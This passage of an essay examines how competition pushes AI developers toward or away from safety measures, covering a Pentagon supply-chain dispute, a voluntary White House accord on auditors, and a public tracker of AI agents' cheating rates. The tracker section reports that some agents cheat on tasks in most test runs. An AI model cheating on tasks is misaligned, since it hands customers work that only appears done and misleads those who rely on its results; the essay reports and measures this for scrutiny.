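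The government refused to accept any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can keep a company out of defence work. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon almost immediately. Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, told a court in March that the government's actions could reduce the company's 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. Anthropic was suing at the time, so it had a reason to emphasise the damage.

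A federal court in California found in August that a designation parallel to the Pentagon's was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But in September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported in October. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its public positions on AI safety could lead to investigations and unfavourable treatment in government purchasing, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*.

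The dispute also seems to have won Anthropic some customers. TechCrunch reported that Claude became the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States on 28 February, the day after the Pentagon announced its decision. The data firm Sensor Tower found that American users deleted ChatGPT almost four times as often that day as the day before. Some people evidently chose between the companies on principle, but others may have just heard of Claude for the first time, and Anthropic had run advertisements during the Super Bowl earlier that month.

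Downloads are also a poor substitute for lost contracts. Anthropic would need more than four million extra subscribers paying 20 dollars a month to replace a billion dollars a year. Its revenue did grow, from about 4.6 billion dollars in all of 2025 to 16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. But much of that growth came from businesses that use Claude to write software, so it shows that Anthropic could afford the dispute, not that it gained financially from it.

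### A shared deadline

When every company has to adopt a measure at the same time, none falls behind its competitors by doing so. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence partly works this way. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in December that the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*).

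Trump had earlier cited competition in rejecting Amodei's call for a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Safety teams and auditors fit that view better than a delay does, because a company can pay for them and still release models as fast as before, but they may achieve less for the same reason.

The accord is voluntary, and in early December nobody could yet know whether all six would meet the deadline. Companies also have to hire auditors a month before they know what standards the auditors should apply, because minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027. A company that wanted to adopt the measure in name only could choose an undemanding auditor and still meet the December deadline.

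### Cheating rates in public

Public comparisons could make safety a point of competition without any agreement between companies. In early December 2026 Gray Swan, a security start-up, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which compares how AI agents behave in the company's own safety tests. One measure is how often an agent cheats on a task, across 25 scenarios. East Money reported these results:

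| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

These differences are large enough to matter to a buyer. In 1,000 similar tasks, the retailer could expect about 8 cases of cheating from the best model and 628 from the worst. Google's two models also have very different scores, so a buyer would learn more from a model's score than from its developer's reputation. But the retailer's tasks may differ from Gray Swan's scenarios, and Gray Swan sells AI security, so it benefits when buyers worry about these problems.

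The tracker is too new to show whether developers will respond. Research on hospitals suggests that they might, even if their customers don't. In Wisconsin, Judith Hibbard and colleagues compared hospitals whose safety scores appeared in a public report with hospitals that received their scores privately or not at all. The publicly scored hospitals made more effort to improve, especially if they had scored badly, but a later study found no significant shift in market share. Their managers seem to have worried more about reputation than about losing patients. Amodei's account of recruiting suggests that AI developers also care about their reputation, at least among potential employees.

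Researchers could test whether developers are training for the ranking by comparing models' improvement on the published scenarios with their improvement on similar scenarios that Gray Swan keeps secret. If only the published scores rose, developers would probably be training for the ranking. Competition can address cheating fairly easily because a cheating agent harms the customer who buys it. Most customers would have much less reason to switch models because of a ranking of how well models refuse to help with weapons.

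### When competition favours a safeguard

Developers have cited competition as a reason to publish safety policies and give evaluators access, and also as a reason to drop a promise to pause, permit weaker safeguards and withhold evidence. Competition tends to encourage measures that recruits or customers can see and reward, and that mostly cost money, which a growing company can replace. It discourages measures that take time or reveal research methods, because a rival can use the time or the methods to get ahead.

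The same safety measure can therefore help a company compete in some ways and hurt it in others. Promising outside evaluators access could help Anthropic's reputation, but publishing all the evaluators' evidence could have helped its rivals. Mowshowitz argues that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators everything that employee-like access promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. An employee who argues for a measure on competitive grounds may persuade the company to announce it, then find colleagues using the same grounds to argue for limiting it.

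Anthropic's costliest decisions don't fit this pattern. It held back Mythos and refused the Pentagon's terms although rivals stood to gain, and it explained both decisions mainly in terms of risk and values. This might mean that moral commitments can make a company accept losses that no business case would justify. The explanations might also reflect what a company can plausibly say in public, since it would be hard to present giving up a lead as a competitive move.

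Competition is also a convenient excuse, because "our competitors would overtake us" sounds more responsible than "we wanted the revenue", and outsiders can rarely check it. A partial test is whether the company supports a rule that would bind everyone, since such a rule would remove the excuse. Amodei has called for laws that would block companies from training or deploying models above certain capability levels unless their safety had improved to match. Anthropic and OpenAI also both endorsed an open letter from 1,224 employees of leading AI companies, which thezvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The employees say that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and they ask the US government to support international work on tools for slowing AI development. They don't ask anyone to slow down yet, so endorsing the letter required very little of the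 companies.
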